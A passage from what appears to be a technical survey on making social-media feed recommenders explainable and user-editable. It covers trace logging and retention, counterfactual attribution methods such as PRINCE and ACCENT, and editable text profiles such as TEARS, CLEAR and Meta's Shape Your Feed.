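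If the model is asked to name the preferences behind its score, its answer is more generated text and may not match what determined the number. A better design is to ask for one score per preference and let ordinary code add them up, as Pilot does with its weights. Each preference's contribution to the total is then exact, although each score is still a model's judgement. With ten preferences and 2,000 posts, however, the model has to produce 20,000 scores instead of 2,000. El Malki and colleagues already consider it too expensive for a big platform to have a large model read every post, and suggest precomputed embeddings as a cheaper alternative.

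### What to log, and for how long

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018), a paper on tracing decisions through connected computer systems, distinguishes two ways of capturing such records. With *disclosed* provenance, programmers specify in the application's code what to record. With *observed* provenance, the surrounding infrastructure records whatever passes through it. Pilot's traces are the disclosed kind, so they are compact and use terms a user might recognise, but they omit anything the programmers didn't think of. Observed records miss less but quickly become enormous. A feed can reasonably combine the two, with detailed traces from the ranking pass and an automatic log of calls to outside services. The log would show that a source timed out or the tagging model failed.

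Even compact traces can produce a lot of data. If each trace takes 300 bytes, a pool of 2,000 posts needs 600 kilobytes per pass. A user who triggers twenty passes a day, by editing rules or refreshing, generates 12 megabytes daily, and 10,000 such users generate 120 gigabytes. That matters on Bluesky, where many of the people who run feeds are unpaid hobbyists who cover the hosting costs themselves. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) report this in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, based on interviews with 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools.

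If the ranker is deterministic, the builder can instead save the pool, the rules, the settings and the time, and rerun the pass when somebody asks. This takes far less space because many passes can share one saved pool. Rerunning the pass repeats the original calculation, which avoids the weakness of after-the-fact explanations, but only if the builder has also kept the same version of the code and the original tags. Asking the language model for new tags could change the answer.

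A system can save storage by keeping full traces only for the posts a user saw, along with a short reason for each hidden post and totals for each rule. This is enough to answer most questions about individual posts, but the deletion test can't be run on past feeds because it needs the scores of posts that ranked too low to be shown.

How long to keep these records depends on who might ask for them. According to AT Protocol's guide, most feeds can discard data older than 48 hours, and traces of single posts could reasonably be discarded at the same time. Totals for each rule need to be kept longer, because most participants in Pilot's second study expected to open the preference store only every week or two. Records that might serve as evidence in an investigation would have to be kept even longer, and Singh and colleagues suggest summarising and compressing them to keep the cost down.

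Records reveal more about a user the longer they are kept. A list of exclusion rules may disclose an illness, a bereavement or a political fear, and the traces also show when the user was reading and what the feed hid from her. Bluesky's requests for custom feeds are signed with the user's key, so an operator can link each trace to an account. Zhou and colleagues note that third-party feeds spread data once held by a single company across a growing number of developers, and that it could leak from any of them.

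Traces can avoid some of the risk by storing a post's address and the word that matched instead of the full text, so that the feed doesn't preserve posts their authors have since deleted. Rollback is more awkward because a history that can restore last week's settings has to keep rules the user has since deleted. A user who deletes a rule about miscarriage may want no record of it kept. She needs a separate command that removes the rule from the history too, with a warning that she won't be able to restore it.

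### What a tool on a closed platform can record

Pilot can trace a post from source to screen because Bluesky lets outsiders fetch posts and supply their own feeds. Zhou and colleagues found that custom feeds still lack detailed interaction data that Bluesky holds. On a closed platform, the usual approach is a browser extension that alters a feed the platform has already ranked. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to building such extensions, calls the full set of candidate posts the *inventory* and warns that access to it determines which changes are possible.

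An extension normally has access to only a small part of the inventory. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X and altered the feeds of all but a control group. Their extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that each platform served and sent them to a separate server, which could reorder, delete or add to them. A trace from that server could fully explain why a post moved from twentieth place to third, but not why the platform had included the post in the items it served, and it would contain nothing about the posts the platform left out. It would also cover only part of many people's reading, because the extension did not work in mobile apps.

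Access to the platform's code only partly closes this gap. Bekavac and Mayer grade each component of X's system by how much of it an outsider can inspect. In the highest grade, both the logic and its values are public. In the second, X sets the values elsewhere. In the third, only the call to a hidden service is visible, and in the fourth, only the component's name. The components that decide filtering and ranking fall into the two lowest grades.

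A builder could label the fields of a trace in the same way. Pilot's age points would get the top grade, and its topic tags would get a lower one because they come from an outside model the builder can't inspect. If an extension can record only "YouTube chose this", that reason would get the lowest grade, but it is better to show the user that than to invent a reason.

Attribution is even harder when a tool tries to influence the platform's choices. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The extension compares each video in YouTube's preloaded queue with the user's stated preferences and removes those she wants to avoid. If fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match something she wants more of, the extension searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube will recommend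 similar ones. If that has too little effect, it inserts a video directly.

Compass can give the exact reason it removed or inserted a video. If it simulates likes for an hour and a science video then appears in YouTube's own queue, the extension can record both events, but YouTube might have recommended the video anyway. An accurate trace would list the simulated likes and the later recommendation separately, without claiming that the likes caused the recommendation.

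## Tracing a learned model's picks back to the user's past actions

Pilot can write "climate +2" in a trace because the user made that rule, but a model that learns from behaviour has no such rule to show. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, in which the model learns a *vector*, or list of numbers, for each user and each item. It often scores an item by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. If a user's vector is (0.9, −0.4, 0.2) and a post's is (0.7, 0.1, 0.5), the post scores 0.63 − 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.69. Training produces these numbers because they predict behaviour well. No position stands for football or climate, so an accurate trace of the calculation could still fail to tell the user why the post was picked.

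It is better to trace a recommendation to the user's own likes, follows and views. She can recognise them and withdraw some of them, and most of what the model has learned about her comes from them. Tracing usually means finding the actions without which the recommendation would have been different.

A past action can affect a recommendation in two ways. It may have been among the examples that trained the model, and the model may also use it as part of the user's history each time it ranks posts. The software can test the effect of the history by removing the action and running the model again, but testing the effect on training exactly requires retraining the model without that action. Studies differ in whether they rerun or retrain the model, so their success rates are hard to compare.

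### Three likes and two posts

In an invented example, a user liked posts a, b and c. The model ranks post X first in her feed and post Y second, and each post's score is the sum of the three likes' contributions.

| | From a | From b | From c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| X's lead | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

Without a, X scores 0.4 and Y scores 0.7, so Y wins. Without b, X still wins by 0.7 to 0.6, and without c it wins by 0.9 to 0.3. The smallest set of actions whose removal changes the top post is therefore {a}. Deleting c would widen X's lead, because c raised Y's score.

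The bottom row matters more than the top one. Suppose she had also liked d, which adds 0.7 to both posts' scores. d would then be the largest contributor to X, but deleting it would still leave X's lead at 0.2. A method that deletes the largest contributors to X first would remove d, then a, and report both, although removing a alone is enough.

Real models' scores rarely break down into such simple sums. The methods below differ mainly in how they fill in a table like this one or what they produce instead.

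### FAIRY: ranking plausible paths

FAIRY, the earliest of them, looks for chains that connect a user to a post instead of filling in the table. It offers these chains as plausible relationships, not causes. To find them, it builds a graph of people, topics and posts using only information the user can see. Every link in a chain must have existed before the user saw the post.

There are far too many chains. Ghazimatin and colleagues hired 20 people to use Quora, a question-and-answer site, and 20 to use the music service Last.fm, for 20 hours each. The average Quora post had about 28,500 chains of up to four links, and the average Last.fm post had about 1,900 of up to five. FAIRY ranks the chains with a model trained on the participants' choices between pairs of them. The model uses features such as a chain's length and how popular its topics are.

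FAIRY did only modestly better than guessing, even at its own goal. On new pairs of chains, it predicted which one a participant would find more relevant 60% of the time on Quora and 56% on Last.fm, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as well at predicting which one they would find more surprising.

### PRINCE: exact answers on a graph

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2020) looks for real causes inside the recommender. Its input is also a graph, but here the recommender itself uses the graph to choose items. Items are scored by a random walk that starts at the user and follows links through things she rated or reviewed to related items and other people. At each step, the walk has a 15% chance of jumping back to the user. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends on it, a measure known as *personalized PageRank*.

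To explain item X, PRINCE considers each possible replacement Y in turn. For every action, it calculates

contribution to X's lead = P(walker takes that link) × [score of X from there − score of Y from there]

where "from there" means that the walk restarts at the item the user acted on, in a graph without any of her actions. PRINCE deletes the action with the largest contribution, then the next largest, until Y overtakes X. It does this for every candidate and reports the smallest set it found.

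This is the procedure from the invented example. Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that it finds a smallest set. Deleting some of a user's links makes the walker take the remaining ones more often, but this multiplies every candidate's score by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The contributions therefore stay valid as deletions accumulate, and PRINCE doesn't have to try every combination.

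The experiment used data from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, with 500 users from each who had between 10 and 100 actions. When the replacement had to come from the original top five, PRINCE had to delete an average of 3.4 actions on Amazon and 1.7 on Goodreads. Choosing deletions only by how much they contributed to X took 4.6 and 2.2. The sets shrank with a wider choice of replacements, because it was easier to find an item that could overtake X. With the top twenty, the Amazon average was 1.8. An explanation took about a millisecond with the scores calculated in advance, and about a minute on Amazon without them.

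In one example, a customer saw a baby stroller because she had given a high rating to a storage unit in the "Baby" category. Without that rating, the top recommendation would have been a Google Chromecast. The link between the storage unit and the stroller is easy to understand. The Chromecast result is just as true of this recommender, but knowing it wouldn't help a user who wanted a different stroller.

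In a survey of 500 crowd workers, 70% found explanations based on a user's own actions more useful than chains running through other people. When workers rated 200 explanations of each kind on a scale from 1 to 3, PRINCE's explanations, which use the user's own actions, averaged 1.91 and the chains averaged 1.78. The workers were imagining themselves as the customer, and no one deleted a rating to see what happened, so the results show only how the explanations read.

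### ACCENT: estimates for neural networks

PRINCE's proof depends on the random walk. In a neural network, the contributions don't simply add up, and removing one training example can change every number in the model. Retraining the model without each action in turn would give the right answer, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as typically infeasible.

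ACCENT, which Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, introduced, estimates the result of retraining instead. It uses *influence functions*, a technique from statistics that approximates how a model's parameters, the numbers it learned, would change if one example were missing:

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is how fast the model's error on action z changes with each parameter. H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the total error curves around the current parameters, and so how far they would move before settling again. To save time, ACCENT updates only the parameters most directly tied to the user and the item.

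ACCENT uses the new parameters to recalculate the scores for X and Y, which shows how the action affects X's lead. To estimate the effect of removing several actions, it adds up their individual effects. Much as PRINCE does, it deletes actions in order of their effect until the estimated lead falls below zero, and repeats this for each possible replacement.

To test the explanations, Tran and colleagues removed the actions ACCENT had named for each of 452 users in MovieLens 100K, a collection of film ratings, then retrained the model and checked whether the predicted replacement ranked first. With replacements drawn from the top five, it did for 57% of users on neural collaborative filtering, with 4.7 actions per explanation, and for 82% on a recommender that also uses relations between films, with 2.8 actions. Methods that ranked actions only by their influence on the recommended film succeeded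 about as often but named roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as many actions, even when they skipped actions that did not narrow that film's lead.

A 57% success rate means the explanation's prediction was wrong for more than two users in five. Tran and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shortcut of updating only a few parameters. On the weaker of the two recommenders, the typical error in the estimated influence of a set was as large as the normal variation in the true influence. They suggest retraining once ACCENT has an answer and having it add more actions if the answer fails. That would help, but it would bring back some of the computation the estimates were meant to avoid.

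ACCENT's results did not hold up well elsewhere. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*, tested it on 100 users per dataset and found success rates of 53–54% on MovieLens and 27–29% on restaurant ratings from Yelp. They also varied the size of the recommender and found that ACCENT generally did worse when the recommender was more accurate. A poor model has low confidence in its top pick, so deleting almost any of the user's past actions changes the pick. This limits ACCENT's usefulness to platforms, which have good reason to use accurate models.

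### Changing the item instead of the history

Another approach keeps the user's history fixed and looks for differences in the item that would change the recommendation. *Reinforced Path Reasoning for Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called CERec, which takes a graph linking users to items and items to attributes such as genre, author or record label. A software agent starts at the recommended item, moves through the graph, and learns by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) to find a similar item that the user would probably not want. The explanation consists of the attributes that this similar item has and the recommended item lacks.

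For one Last.fm listener, CERec explained its recommendation of the pop song "Perfect 10" by pairing it with another song that shared three of its attributes. According to the explanation, "Perfect 10" would not have appeared if its type had been soul and its label Stones Throw.

Wang and colleagues compared CERec's attributes with ones the user supposedly disliked. On Amazon books 24% of CERec's attributes matched, and on Yelp 46%, compared with 13% and 18% for the best alternative. On Amazon books, however, CERec found only 3% of the disliked attributes. The lists of dislikes came from another model, not from users, so the percentages measure how far two models agree rather than how often changing the attributes would have removed the item.

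Attributes do have one advantage for a feed. A user can't change a song's record label, but she can add a filter or a negative weight for soul, and either would also apply to songs she hasn't heard yet.

### Longer histories and newer models

The methods described so far date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly ran on small recommenders. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) retested eleven methods under common conditions in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, this time without retraining. They deleted the actions each method named from the user's history, ran the same model again and checked whether the recommended item had left the top three. With a standard recommender that multiplies vectors, deleting the actions named by PRINCE and ACCENT removed the item from the top three in only 14–27% of cases across three datasets.

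Part of the drop comes from a stricter test. Tran and colleagues required only that a film lose first place, while here it had to fall to fourth or lower. PRINCE's guarantee also didn't apply, because this recommender doesn't use random walks. The stricter test is closer to what a feed's user cares about, since a post that slips from first place to second is still on her screen.

The short explanations seem to be the main problem. On MovieLens-1M, a larger set of film ratings, ACCENT named about one action per explanation and succeeded 18% of the time. LXR, a newer method that trains a separate model to pick out the important actions, named 11 and succeeded 81% of the time.

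Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* by letting each method delete up to 50 films from a user's history to push the top recommendation out of the top five. ACCENT succeeded 99% of the time but deleted about 10 films on average. SPINRec needed about 12, although it had outperformed its rivals in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) when explanations could name only two to four items. Only 7% of ACCENT's successful explanations had fewer than three films.

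Redundancy probably explains much of this. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) starts from the idea that a recommender can work nearly as well on part of a user's history, because some of that history adds little. If a user has liked forty cycling posts, deleting one leaves thirty-nine that show the same interest.

Cahlik and colleagues asked language models to condense the long lists into a phrase, such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s". The phrases read well but lost much of the content. With ACCENT's lists, phrases from the specially trained models matched only 40–49% of the sampled deleted films, and they also matched some films that were not on the list. The models saw only release years and genres, so better descriptions may be possible. A user who acted on the phrase by removing every 1990s comedy from her history would be making a different change from the one the software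 tested. A feed could instead use the phrase as a heading, with the full list underneath and a button that removes exactly those items.

One part of tracing is easier with recommenders built on language models, because they take the user's history as input and the software can hide an event and run the model again. *When History Misleads* (2026) did this with recommenders based on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, and measured how far hiding each event shifted the predictions. The most influential events were barely more likely than random ones to support the item the user went on to choose. The difference was 0.24 percentage points for Llama and 0.42 for Gemma, both compatible with zero.

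That study was about what helps predict the user's choice, not what caused the model's pick. But a label such as "this view shaped your feed the most" gives only the size of the view's effect, not its direction. The view may have pushed the feed towards posts the user doesn't want, which would make it a good candidate for deletion, or it may have kept such posts out.

Influence functions are harder to scale. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) describes calculating with the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, as the obstacle on large datasets. Influence functions also become less accurate as the change to the training data gets bigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* on a small image classifier for which they could compute exact answers. They also found that removing an example and changing its weight can rank the training data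 differently, even when both calculations are exact.

For a feed whose model reads the user's history, the safest choice is to test deletions from that history directly, which matches the immediate effect of a "remove from history" button. Trying each of 500 past actions takes 500 runs of the model, and trying every pair takes another 124,750, so the software still needs something like ACCENT or LXR to suggest likely sets. It can then run the real model on the best few and show only an explanation that passes. For a post already on the screen, the data saved for a rerun must also include the user's history and the model.

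### More than one right answer

Suppose the feed in the invented example has a third candidate, Z, which gets 0.4 from a, nothing from b and 0.35 from c. Its total of 0.75 puts it behind X and Y. Deleting a still brings Y to the top. Deleting b now brings Z to the top, with 0.75 against 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y. Both {a} and {b} are smallest explanations, but deleting one produces a different feed from deleting the other.

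PRINCE reports only one such set. Under its published tie-breaking rule, these scores would produce {a} or {b} depending on whether the software considered Y or Z last. Ghazimatin and colleagues acknowledge that several minimal sets may exist and treat this as unimportant. That is reasonable if the user only wants one true reason, but if she plans to act on it, she may be willing to withdraw one like and not the other. The feed should show her both options, with the post that each deletion would bring up.

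Size is also a crude way to choose between explanations. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) changes a user's ratings instead of deleting them, and gives priority to changes she might find believable. Someone who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars could have given it slightly fewer in a different mood, but a very low rating would be out of character. An explanation that depends on the low rating may seem irrelevant even if it is correct.

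### What the user's own actions leave out

Liking post *a* may add 0.6 to post X's score only because thousands of other people liked both. Their actions are as necessary to the result as the user's, but an explanation that names only *a* leaves them out. This omission is partly deliberate, because the user can't change what other people did and naming them could expose them. About 75% of the workers in PRINCE's survey objected to appearing in other people's explanations or wanted to be anonymous.

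Explanations that include everyone's data can also become extremely large. Nguyen and colleagues tested methods that may delete any user's actions from the graph. On MovieLens-1M, one method removed the item from the top three 89% of the time, but it deleted about 9,800 interactions on average, while a typical user in that dataset has 95. An explanation that leaves other people out, however, can go out of date. If other people's behaviour changes and the model is retrained, the like it cites may no longer be what keeps the post on top, even though the user has done nothing.

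Some posts have no explanation in the user's history. A feed may show a few posts as experiments, to find out whether she likes something new. If a post was picked at random, deleting past likes may have no reliable effect on it. A search for the smallest set of past actions that explains the post could still return one if deleting a like happens to change the random draw. The software should record that a post is an experiment when it picks it, and include that in the explanation along with a control over how often experiments appear.

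The feed's choices also shape the history that these methods take as given. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) contrasts the usual methods, which treat the data as coming from outside the system, with systems whose decisions affect the data they later collect. Suppose the feed showed the user b only because she had liked a. If she had never liked a, she would not have liked b, and X would have scored 0.1. If she deletes her like of a today, her like of b remains, and X scores 0.4. Explanations should therefore be worded "if you remove this like" and not "if you had never liked this", unless the software has calculated the second case.

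### Actions that cannot be undone

A user can withdraw a like or unfollow an account. If the explanation for a post is that she watched a video, however, she can act on it only if the platform lets her remove that view from the history its model uses.

Even then, the model may retain what it learned from the view in training. Liu and colleagues tried a substitute for retraining that takes less computation: they removed an action from the data and continued training the existing model. Explanations based on this method succeeded at most 10% of the time. They conclude that continued training doesn't remove the influence of an action the model has already been trained on. The test also used a different type of recommender from the one they used for ACCENT, so this lasting influence may not explain the whole gap in success rates. Still, a platform has good reason not to promise that a deletion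 has taken full effect until it has retrained the model or checked the result.

The search can account for this by considering only actions the user can withdraw. If a in the invented example is a view that the platform won't remove, only b and c are left. X then stays ahead of Y whatever she deletes, by 0.7 to 0.6 without b, 0.9 to 0.3 without c, and 0.6 to 0.1 without either. The explanation can still show her that the view caused the recommendation, but the control beside it has to be something else, such as a filter or a negative weight on the post's topic.

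## Making the recommender work from a profile the user can read and edit

The methods in the previous section start from a model nobody can read and work backwards to something the user did. A recommender can instead start from a readable description of the user's interests and compare posts with it. If the description includes "climate", the recommender can trace a post to that entry, and the user can delete the entry without searching through years of likes.

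Pilot's preference store is one such description, made of rules the user has approved. Most of the systems in this section instead write the profile from the user's behaviour and then let her correct it. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* divides the job into writing a short summary of what a user likes and ranking items from that summary. The ranking can only be as good as the summary, so the summary must be short enough to check and detailed enough to recommend from.

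### From tags to sentences

*SciNUP* (2025), a paper on recommending scientific literature, describes an early readable profile that Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan proposed in 2019. It built sentences from templates and a user's keywords or tags. Goyal and colleagues credit the 2019 work with letting people adjust the recommender's model of them directly, instead of managing large amounts of feedback on single items.

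*TEARS* (Penaloza, Gouvert and colleagues, 2024) compares its main system with a simple tag profile. Each genre's weight is its share of the genre labels on everything the user liked. Someone who liked six dramas, three comedies and a western would have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and could raise the weight for westerns to 0.4. The arithmetic is easy to check, but users can't ask for slow films about grief unless a tag for them exists.

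TEARS replaces the weights with about 170 words of prose. A language model writes the text from up to 50 of the user's ratings, with instructions to leave out titles. A smaller model turns the text into a vector, which the recommender uses to rank items. The vector is as unreadable as those in the previous section, but if it is the recommender's only information about the user, she can change all of that information by editing the text.

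*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents CCBR, a system that uses models that handle images, video or sound to describe each item in words. It then summarises the descriptions of whatever the user bought, watched or played. This could suit a feed, where a new video often has no useful title and no likes yet.

### What the profile costs in accuracy

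A text profile of a few hundred words holds less information than a long behavioural record, so recommendations based on it are likely to be somewhat less accurate. The table compares the best behavioural model in each test with the best result from a text profile alone. The scores are NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a recommender ranks the items a user later chose nearer the top. TEARS counts the first 20 places and CCBR the first 100, so scores are comparable only within a row.

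| System | Items | Behaviour | Text profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEARS | films (MovieLens-1M) | 0.277 | 0.272 | −2% |
| TEARS | films (Netflix) | 0.540 | 0.509 | −6% |
| TEARS | books | 0.180 | 0.160 | −11% |
| CCBR | films (MovieLens-20M) | 0.515 | 0.496 | −4% |
| CCBR | clothes | 0.270 | 0.222 | −18% |
| CCBR | songs | 0.462 | 0.338 | −27% |

Öncel and colleagues describe CCBR as competitive with standard models, which is fair for films but hard to accept for songs. Words probably capture a film's plot better than how a song sounds, and CCBR also withholds artists' names from the models that write the profile.

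Mixing the two kinds of information can recover the loss. TEARS combines its text vector with one learned from behaviour:

user vector = α × text vector + (1 − α) × behaviour vector

With a well-chosen α, the mix slightly beat every behavioural model in Penaloza and colleagues' own tests. When Öncel and colleagues retested it on other data with α fixed at 0.5, it scored lower for films, clothes and songs than the behavioural models it was built on.

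### How far an edit moves the ranking

Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that a recommender will respond to edits. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt a 2024 system that predicts film ratings from a written profile. Its typical error was 0.952 stars, close to the 0.925 of a standard behavioural model. They then edited a profile to say the user loved crime and mystery thrillers instead of romantic comedies, and scored 330 films under each version. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 stars for crime films, 0.066 for action films and 0.059 for romances, differences small enough to be chance. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

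Mamie and van den Bergh trace the failure to how the model learned. Every training example was a film the user had chosen and reviewed, so the model never saw a person paired with a film that didn't suit them. It could predict ratings quite well with little more than a sum:

rating ≈ how generously this user rates + how well people rate this film

The profile mostly affects the first term, which is the same for every film, so editing the profile mostly raises or lowers all the predictions together without changing their order. This was the case even though the profile was the model's only information about the user. Mamie and van den Bergh suggest training the model to rank instead, using examples of items the user did not choose.

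Other systems do respond, though often weakly. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to users' profiles asking for more or less of one of 94 topics (19 film genres and 75 content warnings such as "the dog dies"). A small, dated language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then scored 100 films, half of which had the topic. They measured the chance that a random film with the topic ranked above a random film without it. Asking for more raised that chance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. The chance moved in the requested direction for 89 topics when the sentence asked for more and for 76 when it asked for less.

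Requests based on content warnings had less effect than requests about genres. Asking to avoid films where the dog dies moved those films by only 0.1 points. When Zhou and colleagues told the model which films contained the topic, the average effect of asking for less of it grew from 2.7 points to 16.8, so the model had mainly lacked information about which films the request applied to. A newer model would have more information about films, but it would have none about what happens in a video posted this morning unless the feed supplied a description or the video itself.

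Requests to see less can also backfire. When Zhou and colleagues tried a faster ranker that compares embeddings of the profile and the film, a topic rose by 4.7 points if the profile included a sentence rejecting it. They suspect that any mention of a topic, liked or disliked, brings the profile closer to films about it. In CCBR, deleting every mention of a genre from the profile worked, but changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" reliably reduced horror only after Öncel and colleagues trained the system on profiles that included dislikes. A feed whose ranker has this problem should turn "no horror" into a filter and keep it out of the profile text.

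### Shape Your Feed: from a request to a changed ranking

In all of those tests, researchers or their software wrote the edits, and the items were mostly films. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta tested on a live feed. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for more tech news without the AI hype. She can speak or type this request to Meta's assistant, or type it on a settings page. She can also tap a "pill" on a post, which is a short reason that a language model generated for that specific post.

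A language model infers what she wants and updates her "Semantic Profile", a partly structured text that lists her interests, her dislikes and how strong each one is. The model merges duplicates, strengthens interests that recur, removes contradictions and adds related interests. For each new positive interest, in this case tech news, the system searches Meta's inventory in the background and saves the posts she seems most likely to engage with.

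When she next loads her feed, the system adds some of the saved posts to the usual candidates. A version of Llama 3 8B that Meta trained for this task reads the profile and gives every candidate a match score, which is negative for posts that fit a dislike. The system drops posts that score below a threshold and ranks the others by

final score = α × match + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

It can also attach a short reason to the top posts, such as "Because you asked for more" followed by the topic.

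Xu and colleagues checked the match scores against 1,029 human-labelled examples. The model was right 95.8% of the time, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most posts match nothing in a profile. It missed about a quarter of the posts that did match, and about a quarter of the matches it reported were wrong.

The live test ran for several months on a random share of adult users in the United States and Canada. Users who got both the pills and the new ranking disliked 2.74% fewer posts and dismissed 1.70% fewer than users with the ordinary feed, and they scored 0.16% higher on a measure of how far they took up new interests. Another group, which got the pills without the new ranking, showed no significant change on any of the three measures, so the improvement came from acting on the feedback. The percentages average over everyone in the test, including people who never gave feedback,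 so the effect on those who did may have been much larger.

In this test, the system took input only from the pills. Typed and spoken requests, which are harder to interpret because they don't have to refer to a post, have not been tested on the live feed.

Xu and colleagues write that users must be able to view and modify what the system has inferred, and they call the profile editable. Users can add preferences on the settings page, and the assistant confirms that it has processed a request. But the paper doesn't describe a screen that lists the whole profile, or a test of whether users could find and fix mistakes in it. Mistakes seem likely because the model adds interests the user never mentioned. For example, if the model interprets "AI hype" as all news about AI, the user won't be able to tell from a message confirming "less AI hype".

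### When the profile describes the feed without governing it

*Edit fidelity* is the degree to which editing a visible preference changes later rankings as the edit specifies. Goyal and colleagues propose it as an evaluation target, which they call "memory edit fidelity", and argue that a visible memory has to control the ranking and not merely summarise it. A profile can summarise a user's taste very well and still have low edit fidelity, because the ranker may get the same information from the user's behaviour.

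The Shape Your Feed formula shows how this can happen. In an invented example, α is 0.3 and match scores run from −1 to 1. The user has watched a lot of football, so the system predicts engagement of 0.9 for a football post and 0.4 for a pottery post. Her profile lists football.

| Edit | Football | Pottery | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 + 0.63 = 0.93 | 0 + 0.28 = 0.28 | football |
| delete football, add pottery | 0 + 0.63 = 0.63 | 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58 | football |
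| "less football", add pottery | −0.3 + 0.63 = 0.33 | 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58 | pottery |

After the first edit, her profile lists pottery but not football. The edit cut football's lead from 0.65 to 0.05, but she still sees the football post at the top. Pottery would rank first if α were above ⅓. It also ranks first if she writes "less football", because stating a dislike adds a penalty, while deleting an interest only removes its bonus. Few users would guess that these two edits have different effects.

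Whoever sets α therefore decides how much an edit changes the recommendations. In TEARS, edits had more effect as α rose, but accuracy peaked at an intermediate value, so a platform that tunes α for accuracy alone will choose a value that weakens its users' edits. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar weighted term for what a user has asked for and suggests that platforms could let users set the weight. In its study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with CTRL-Rec than with traditional controls, and engagement did not fall.

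*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) reports how well edits work in a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. The system infers interests from behaviour and shows users some of them in plain words. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of these entries, they rated about 88.5% accurate. This figure measures how well the profile describes people, not edit fidelity. SciNUP cites a music study that found only a weak link between how well a profile seemed to represent someone and how well it worked for recommendation.

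Edits to CLEAR have measurable effects. On the day users added interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them, though some of these videos would have appeared anyway. When Guo and colleagues switched off the parts of the system that act on added interests, one after another, the rate fell by a total of 33.5 points. Searching for matching videos accounted for 13.7 points, reserving places near the top for 11.1, and raising scores in the ranking for 8.7, though another order of removal could have split the total differently. The pottery example covers only the change to ranking scores, and raising α has no effect for a user whose candidate pool contains no pottery.

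Showing one matching video in a day of mostly football videos is also a low standard. Among users with a stated interest, 82.6% received recommendations in which at least 5% of the videos matched their stated interests, so inferred preferences could still determine most of the feed.

It is harder to judge how well removing an interest works. Removed interests reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often after 28 days with an improved method than with the existing filter, but Guo and colleagues don't report how many still came back.

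### When stated wishes and later behaviour conflict

Users who rejected an entry in their CLEAR profile said in 41% of cases that they had viewed such content without being interested in it, and in 29% that the interest had passed. The opinion essay *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing her content about the illness. If she removes the topic and later reads one more article about it, the designer must have decided in advance whether the removal still applies.

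CLEAR stores what a user adds or removes separately from what it infers, and her version takes precedence until she changes it. Edits are less certain to keep their effect in Shape Your Feed, because the profile is retained for a limited, unstated period and her later behaviour continues to affect the half of the score based on engagement.

An interest may stay in the user's profile but lose its effect on the feed. CLEAR raises the ranking of a newly added interest only temporarily, and its underlying recommender keeps learning from what the user watches. If she adds pottery and then skips most pottery videos, the entry stays in her profile while her predicted engagement with pottery drops. Users did skip videos that matched their stated interests more often than other recommendations, and spent 10% less time on each, although they liked 11.55% of them compared with 9.90% of the others. A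 ranker that learned mainly from watch time would gradually show these users less of what they had asked for. CLEAR counteracts this by searching for new videos when a stated interest hasn't appeared for a while.

When a user's behaviour conflicts with her profile, the feed should sometimes follow the behaviour, or at least ask her about it. Someone who asked for marathon training in January and has skipped every post about it since March may have forgotten the entry. Goyal and colleagues warn about this kind of preference debt. Trattner would let later behaviour adjust a soft request such as "show less", but would keep an explicit pause or removal in force for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. For the marathon entry, the feed could respond to the skipped posts by asking whether she still wants it, and leave the decision to her.

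### What a readable profile gives away

A written profile lets anyone with access to the account read and copy information that the platform already held as a vector. A relative who picks up a user's phone could understand an entry reading "fertility treatment", but not a vector that reflects the user's worries about fertility. Goyal and colleagues add that if people can carry written profiles from one service to another, someone has to settle who owns them and who can delete them.

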